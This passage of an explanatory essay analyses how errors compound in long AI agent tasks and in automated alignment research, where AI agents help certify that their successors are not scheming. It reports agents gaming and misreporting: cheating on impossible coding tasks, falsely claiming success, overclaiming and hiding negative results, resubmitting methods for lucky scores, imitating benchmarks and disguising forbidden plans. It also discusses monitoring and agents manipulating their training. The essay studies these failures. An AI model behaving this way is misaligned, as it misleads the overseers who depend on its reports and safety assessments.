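| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% | 14% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 0% | 16% | 7% |

The apparent failure rate falls by three-quarters because agents almost never complete the longer hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

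Zhao's proof applies to METR's curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1 or less, a mix of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly this curve, and so can a mix of tasks with rising hazards if their difficulty varies enough. The same is true of the Weibull curve, which has shape parameter k. In a standard model where difficulty multiplies the hazard, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that the k within each task is at least 0.6.

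Running each task twice provides some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds. With constant hazards, k is 1, so the second task is twice as long as the first. In the example, two runs of a four-hour task both succeed 29% of the time on average, the same as the success rate for one run of an eight-hour task.

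When Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a declining hazard. The main estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the older dataset and nine of ten in the newer one. In the newer dataset, however, the estimates no longer pointed to a rising hazard for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

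Even repeated runs settle the question only if the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Final outcomes usually do not reveal when this assumption is false, so Zhao tested it directly.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of arithmetic in which each value depends on the previous one:

xₖ = aₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

The prompt contained the starting value and the lists of a's and b's. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

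Repeating the experiment on new problems gave differences of 9.5 to 14 percentage points, compared with 15.5 in the first experiment. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. Most of the effect for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (word fragments). For gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half of the effect.

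An error rate measured on short tasks can be far too low for long ones. Qwen3-8B completed 87% of the 24-step tasks. At a constant error rate per step, it would have completed about 76% of the 48-step tasks, but Zhao's figures imply that it completed at most 22%.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to the short-task level. Dividing a long project at verified results may therefore both remove earlier errors and make the next stage easier. However, the evidence comes from two small models and one artificial task, and neither model was working as an agent.

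### Runs that recover, and runs that do not

An error doesn't always ruin a run, because an agent may notice and correct it. A simple model of recovery has three states:

- **Clean:** everything the agent relies on is correct.
- **Contaminated:** the agent relies on a wrong result and carries on.
- **Failed:** the run has stopped without a result.

Suppose a clean run has a 1% chance of becoming contaminated at each step. In the last three rows of the table, an agent in a contaminated run also has a 10% chance of noticing the error at each step.

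| Response to errors | Clean after 100 steps | Contaminated | Failed | Clean share of unfailed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never notices | 37% | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| Agent notices and stops | 37% | 4% | 59% | 90% |
| Agent repairs half, stops for half | 59% | 6% | 35% | 90% |
| Agent repairs all it notices | 91% | 9% | 0% | 91% |

Stopping contaminated runs doesn't increase the number of sound results, but it makes a finished result much more trustworthy. Repair also increases the number of sound results. In the last row, the clean share levels off at 91% however long the run continues, for the same reason that probability levels off in Roush's long arguments.

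Real agents may seldom repair their errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on as before. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

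An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. Going back to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

These figures do not give a recovery rate for the three-state model because the sample contains only failed runs, which leaves out every run in which agents corrected an error and then succeeded. Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues had no second set of human annotations to compare with its work. Existing human labels marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of it in 59% of them. A fault can begin before the decisive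 mistake, so the two need not coincide. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in isolated environments, so results may differ for research tasks.

Recovery also depends on how good the checks are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each new result and tries again after a rejection, up to R attempts per step. If everything so far is correct, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and a result that passes is wrong with probability at most α. The probability that all N steps stay clean is then at least

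[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

With 100 steps, 12 attempts per step, ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.02%, this probability is 0.956. If α is 1%, it drops to 0.36, and even unlimited attempts would raise it only to 0.37, because more attempts make the run less likely to stop without making the accepted results more reliable. To keep the same guarantee, a chain ten times as long needs a check that lets errors through at about a tenth of the rate.

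### Voting on every step

Success rates can stay high over long chains. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves discs between three pegs one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

The system, MAKER, asked for each move separately and collected votes until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. The winning answer is then right with probability

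1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

and raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. With p = 0.99, a lead of two votes gives practically no chance of a perfect run, three votes give 34%, and four give 99%. The required lead grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. MAKER used a more accurate model and a lead of three, and it made all the moves without an error. Von Neumann's circuits could not remove errors so completely because the components that took the majority also failed, whereas an ordinary program counts MAKER's votes.

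The formula requires that votes on a step be independent and that the right answer be the more likely one at every step. In a preliminary test, the model answered each of 10,000 steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence predicts. Discarding such answers removed many of these double errors, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

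A few misleading steps would make the method fail. Suppose that at 10 of the million steps the model has a 40% chance of being right. With a lead of three, voting gets each of these steps right 23% of the time, and all ten right in less than one in a million runs. Requiring a larger lead would lower these chances further, just as adding voters made majority votes less accurate on misleading questions.

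### Audits of complete research projects

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 complete research runs. Eight combinations of model and software each worked on 100 tasks drawn from published science, starting with planning the research and ending with reviewing their own reports. An AI judge read the code, logs, data and report from each run and looked for 45 kinds of failure. The table gives one common failure from each stage.

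| Stage | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Measuring something other than what the task required | 68.1% |
| Literature search | Searching too little | 54.9% |
| Execution | Running code that differs from the described method | 72.1% |
| Analysis | Drawing a conclusion that the method does not support | 77.5% |
| Writing | Overclaiming and hiding negative results | 78.1% |
| Self-review | Finding a critical flaw and leaving the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |

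In one run, an agent reported that a simple forecasting model had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network was almost certainly broken, but it still opened the abstract with that finding. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures in the audit.

The rates in the table are unsuitable for a series model. The failures overlap, so the share of runs free of all six could be anything from zero to 17.5%, and a run with one of these failures may still reach a true conclusion. The judge also makes mistakes. On 50 runs labelled by experts, about 85% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels, and it found about 81% of the failures the experts had found.

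Many errors arise when an agent reports its work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) re-analysed a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity check, although in a sample of 30, a second judge passed twice as many as the first. Human annotators then traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

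*FARS* (2026) reports lower rates for another automated system, based on human reviewers who compared papers with their code and logs. The reviewers found contradictory numbers in 13.1% of cases, fabricated experimental results in 7.4%, and mathematical or logical errors in 2.5%. The audits used different tasks and standards, so the difference in rates does not show that one system is more reliable than another.

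Auditors need access to the working files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 81.5% when the auditor also had the working files. The gap is a serious problem for ordinary peer review, where referees often see only the paper.

Separate auditing agents can catch some errors before a project ends. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used them at every step of an automated reanalysis of published papers. In the first round, the auditors found errors that needed fixing in the work on 49 papers. After the last round, 108 serious findings remained unresolved across 69 papers, and 14 of these findings could change an estimate.

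### From puzzles and software to research

MAKER's success depended on conditions that are rare in research. The prompt contained a correct strategy, each move required only the current position of the discs and the previous move, and votes counted as agreeing only if they matched exactly. Two agents planning an experiment will rarely give identical answers, and if both make the same poor choice, voting will select it. Voting probably suits routine parts of research better, such as copying numbers from tables or checking short calculations.

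Software tasks resemble research more closely because agents have to plan and use tools. But a program could score every task in METR's suite automatically, and many of the failures that Fei and colleagues found would not show up in a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found a similar gap in two case studies. The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 survey respondents had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The experts mainly criticized the research itself, for problems such as hand-picked test cases and a lack of original contribution.

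An agent's steps are also easy to confuse with research results. The runs that Fei and colleagues studied averaged 92 actions. Suppose a run of that length produced one result, each action had a 0.1% chance of an error that ruined the result, and the agent repaired none of these errors. About 9% of results would then be faulty, and in a chain of dependent results the probability of support would fall to one half after seven or eight results. Using 0.1% as the error rate per result in the series model would wrongly give 693 results.

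*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, leaves open whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be. Until one exists, the most direct way to estimate an agent's error rate in a field is to test a random sample of its finished results in that field.

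## Whether many automated research results can support a safety assessment

Testing a random sample of finished results works only if someone can tell which of them are right, and that can be the hardest part of AI safety research. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and AI companies hope to hand much of it to AI agents. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automating this research could make a dangerous system look safe even if no agent tries to mislead anyone.

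They consider a plan in which many copies of one AI system, Agent N, work with people to study its more capable successor, Agent N+1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

### The argument premise by premise

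1. People have to infer safety from indirect measures. They cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens, so they rely on honesty tests, readings of the system's internal activity and experiments on weaker models.
2. Judging what these measures show about the real system is hard, and human judgement about it is often wrong in systematic ways.
3. The errors that survive review are the ones that reviewers miss. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be convincing.
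4. The results share sources of error, because the agents have the same weights and training data, the reviewers have similar biases, and the papers use the same assumptions and methods.
5. Trial and error may not correct a mistake in time, because the mistake could lead to the deployment of a dangerous system.

The conclusion is that an assessment can be badly overconfident even if no single paper is wrong.

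Bowkis and colleagues support the second premise with an example from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led the field to abandon it. The example shows that a whole field can misjudge its evidence, but not how often that happens.

The third premise needs qualifying because a larger share of invisible errors doesn't imply a larger number of them. Suppose that 1,000 papers contain 90 errors that reviewers can spot and 10 that they can't. If training removes 80 of the visible errors, the invisible share rises from 10% to 50%, but the same 10 errors get past review. More will do so only if training also produces new convincing errors, or if reviewers who see fewer mistakes begin to check less carefully.

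Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect new kinds of error. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested, a mistake that a human researcher is unlikely to make or look for. Agents might also use arguments that people can't follow, and reviewers might rush because there are so many papers. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These tests show that agents make serious errors, but people caught those failures, so the tests don't show that such errors escape review.

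The fourth premise has the most direct support, since several studies have measured strong correlations between the errors of different AI models. Copies of a single model are likely to share even more errors.

### Ten papers that share one framework

In the central example, Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, a theory that explains an AI model's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. The numbers here are illustrative because Bowkis and colleagues give none.

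Suppose Agent N+1 is scheming in 2,000 of 10,000 possible cases. If the agent is not scheming, all ten papers give reassuring results. If it is scheming and the framework is right, each paper independently has a 50% chance of being reassuring anyway. There is a 5% chance that the framework is wrong, in which case all ten papers are reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming.

| How the assessor treats the 5% doubt | Scheming cases that pass all ten papers | Probability of scheming |
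|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 2 | 0.02% |
| Counts it separately in each paper | 3 | 0.04% |
| Counts it once for all ten | 102 | 1.3% |

Only the last row is correct. In the second row, no paper contains a mistake and each correctly allows for the 5% doubt, but the assessor combines the papers as if each had its own framework. This makes the resulting estimate about 32 times too low.

Ten more papers of the same kind would lower the true figure only from 1.26% to 1.23%, because of the 1/s ceiling on agreeing results. Evidence that reduced the doubt about the framework to 1% would lower the true figure to 0.27%.

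Even 1.3% may be too low, because it assumes that the framework is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the agent is scheming. If half, rather than a fifth, of the cases with a wrong framework involve scheming, the probability rises to about 3%. The assessor therefore needs to ask how likely the framework is to be wrong if the agent is scheming.

Giving AI-written papers less weight because they are known to be unreliable helps only if there are few of them. In the example, each paper multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by 2 if the framework is right. A cautious assessor who uses 1.2 instead would multiply the odds by only 6 after ten papers, less than the roughly 20 that the evidence justifies, but by about 80 million after 100 papers. When agents can produce papers in bulk, the assessor needs to limit how much all the papers together can change the odds, as well as discount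 each one.

### Ten generations of certificates

The plan starts with a trusted Agent 0, which helps certify Agent 1, which helps certify Agent 2, and so on. The series model fits this chain well because if a scheming agent is certified, it is unlikely to correct that error when it helps certify its successor.

If each of ten certificates has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To raise this to 0.95, each certificate would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues add that each assessment must also estimate whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the next generation. If this second condition also holds with probability 0.95 each time, the chance that both conditions hold for ten generations is about 0.36.

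The result changes if developers reuse a method. Suppose each method has a 5% chance of being flawed, and a certificate is wrong if every method behind it is flawed. The table gives the probability that all ten certificates are right.

| Methods behind each certificate | Flaws arise separately each generation | A flaw is present throughout or never |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Two, with unrelated flaws | 0.975 | 0.9975 |
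| Two, with the same flaw | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The whole chain is more likely to hold when its generations share a flaw, for the same reason that clustered errors break fewer chains of premises. But if two methods within the same generation share a flaw, the second method adds no benefit.

The right-hand column does not justify using one method forever. If the method is flawed, all ten certificates are wrong together, and a clean record would not reveal the flaw, because a flawed method would have produced the same record. A method that works at first may also stop working as agents become more capable. If it has a 5% chance of failing at the first generation and a 5% chance of ceasing to work at each later one, the probability that all ten certificates are right falls back to 0.60. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to manipulate its own training. Every paper that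 assumed this was impossible would then fail at the same time.

In most sciences, a wrong result eventually conflicts with an experiment or leads to a device that doesn't work. In this plan, the clearest test of a certificate is how the agent behaves after deployment. If evidence of scheming takes two generations to appear, a wrong certificate for Agent 3 will already have helped to produce Agents 4 and 5. If Agent 3 is powerful enough to do irreversible harm, the evidence may come too late to be useful. Errors about weaker agents are easier to survive, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. But methods developed on these models may stop working on more capable ones.

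### When a benchmark decides what works

Automated alignment research has already succeeded on problems with a measurable target. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a project at the AI company Anthropic on ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

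For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks and gave it zero unless it improved on all of them. It also rejected models that had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents and used Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, as a final test.

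The top method improved the hidden benchmark score for all ten problems. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and models trained with them did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri audit. Using several different benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimized a single benchmark did not find a fix that generalized.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest would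 typically be about 5 points too high.

Some agents tried to exploit that noise. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) for cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 runs the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Only one flagged run reached the top three for its problem, and none produced a method that the researchers reported. The true rate of cheating is probably higher than 2.4%, because Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have been convinced by some of its own tricks. Chen and colleagues also warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

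In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is the closest test so far of one step in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe. But Sonnet 5 optimized for the same audit that measured its success, and nobody used the result to decide whether the model was safe to deploy.

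In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The paper's more cautious wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is better because people chose the benchmarks and an AI model graded some of the answers.

The study therefore mostly avoids the second premise rather than refuting it. It shows that agents can improve a score once people have decided what to measure, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They also note that unknown or rare failures have no benchmark. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of showing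 it.

The study also provides some support for the fourth premise. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of training techniques. Even hundreds of successful methods of the same type are weak evidence that this type of method has no hidden weakness.

### Starting with research that experiments can check

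Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that automation is worth attempting despite such problems. If AI greatly speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety research still depends on slow and scarce human labour, safety work may not keep up. Carlsmith's first goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence and would help with the remaining safety work.

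Carlsmith would begin with research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Agents could do much of this work and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual research, which people evaluate mostly by thinking about an argument and deciding whether it seems right. Other sciences also have trouble evaluating AI-written research, so companies will have commercial reasons to work on the problem. Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance of success but could plausibly fail.

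Several people questioned the first stage in the online discussion of the essay. One found two estimates of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The shorter figure came from measuring how fast the chemical left the gap between cells and assuming reabsorption removed it. The commenter believes most of it drifted away instead. Repeating the experiment would give 1 millisecond every time, just as measuring more oil drops gave Millikan the same wrong charge.

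Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment could probably test it. The commenter answered that people can usually check whether a gap that an AI points out is real, but cannot check an AI's report that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for a safety assessment, because the assessor needs to know that no important premise is missing.

Another reply concerns a method for testing whether an AI's skill extends to work that people cannot judge. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they could train an AI on level 1 and use its performance on level 2 as evidence about level 3. The commenter objects that the AI may have learned to produce answers that look good to people. At levels 1 and 2, the answers that look good are also good, so the test cannot distinguish this AI from one that learned to produce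 good answers.

A third commenter points out that developers can judge progress in AI capabilities by measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas people judge alignment by their fallible opinions and may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith largely agrees and supports limits on the pace of AI development even if automated alignment research succeeds.

### Drawing the dependencies

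Engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a tool used in these arguments, the Bayesian network, which is a graph of uncertain claims. Each claim has a probability for every combination of states of the claims that point to it.

For the ten-paper example, the network would have twelve yes-or-no claims: whether the agent is scheming, whether the framework is right, and whether each paper is reassuring. Describing every possible dependence among twelve claims takes 4,095 numbers. The network needs only 43, because it treats the papers as independent once we know whether the agent is scheming and whether the framework is right. It would give the correct 1.3%, but if nobody thought to include the framework, the same software would give 0.04%, with no sign that anything was wrong. It is therefore sensible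 to add a point to the network for unknown common causes, as engineers do with the beta-factor model, and try several values for it.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses such a network to study a safety case supported by a long test without failures and a proof that the software meets its specification. The test is convincing only if it can recognize a failure, and the proof only if the specification is right. Doubts about the two tend to be correlated. In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the remaining doubt to a third.

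In other examples, adding a successful proof lowered confidence. A simplified version of the model shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 programs go through both stages:

| | Before checking | After the test | After the test and the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right specification, program sound | 720 | 720 | 504 |
| Right specification, program faulty | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong specification, program sound | 50 | 50 | 50 |
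| Wrong specification, program faulty | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Faulty share | 23% | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The test uses the same wrong specification as the proof, so neither catches those 50 faulty programs. The proof attempt fails for 30% of the sound programs with a correct specification but always succeeds when the specification is wrong. A successful proof is therefore slight evidence that the specification is wrong, and a wrong specification also undermines the test. Littlewood and Wright do not say how often this happens in practice. By the same reasoning, a second body of reassuring papers from automated research can weaken a safety assessment if such papers are easier to produce under a mistaken framework.

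Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain why simpler formulas are often unsuitable for safety cases. They used to apply the product rule of the series model or, to allow for correlation, its worst-case bound. Both formulas give lower confidence as claims are added to the argument, even when the added claims provide backup. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula based on why a conclusion has several supporting claims, and use Bayesian networks for more complicated dependencies.

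They also warn that numbers can create false confidence. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low. Their method therefore has people examine the argument's logic and look for objections before assigning any probabilities.

Even a well-drawn network needs reliable inputs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about the use of AI in cyberattacks and conjectures that it would be very hard to reach high enough confidence in the lowest-level claims, especially those about future events. This conjecture applies to an argument that needs several independent claims to all be true. The paper suggests that an argument with several different lines of support might do better, but this depends on whether the lines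 fail together.

### Condensing many papers into a few

Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, in which an agent regularly turns a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results. A second agent would then try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new results alone, and its accuracy would be the score.

People could examine five results far more carefully than 5,000, and would have fewer correlations to estimate. But the score rewards agreement with the original papers, not truth. If those papers share a false framework, a condensed version that reproduces their conclusions perfectly will contain the same error. It could even leave the framework unstated, if the predicting agent already assumes it.

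The method would be more useful if each condensed result had to list its assumptions and include a prediction that people could test without relying on those assumptions. In the ten-paper example, a list that led people to test the framework would help more than any number of extra papers. Asking an agent to pick the most important existing papers is riskier because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, the assessment then depends on the agent's judgement.

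### Mapping which safety techniques fail together

Developers can also rely less on a single assessment by combining safety techniques that fail for different reasons. As in any parallel model, this helps less when the failures are more correlated.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) charts seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. The chart shows all three as vulnerable to the same five conditions, including deceptive behaviour that emerges early in training and tasks that are not much easier to evaluate than to perform. Using all three together may therefore add much less protection than it seems to.

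A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which developers adjust a model's internal activity. The only condition on the chart that clearly threatens both is that the model generalizes from its training in dangerous ways. Dung and Mai write at one point that representation engineering avoids this problem too, but in their detailed analysis they list the problem as a key failure mode. Their text and chart are also inconsistent about whether another technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory.

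The chart shows where to look for shared failures, but it cannot provide the probabilities that a safety assessment needs. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs 10% of the time, and two techniques fail only under that condition, each in half of the cases and independently of the other. Each technique then fails 5% of the time overall, and both fail together 2.5% of the time. That is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent overall, but half the 5% expected if they always failed together. To estimate such rates, researchers would have to test the techniques on the same models, including some with deliberately planted faults, and record how often both miss the same fault.
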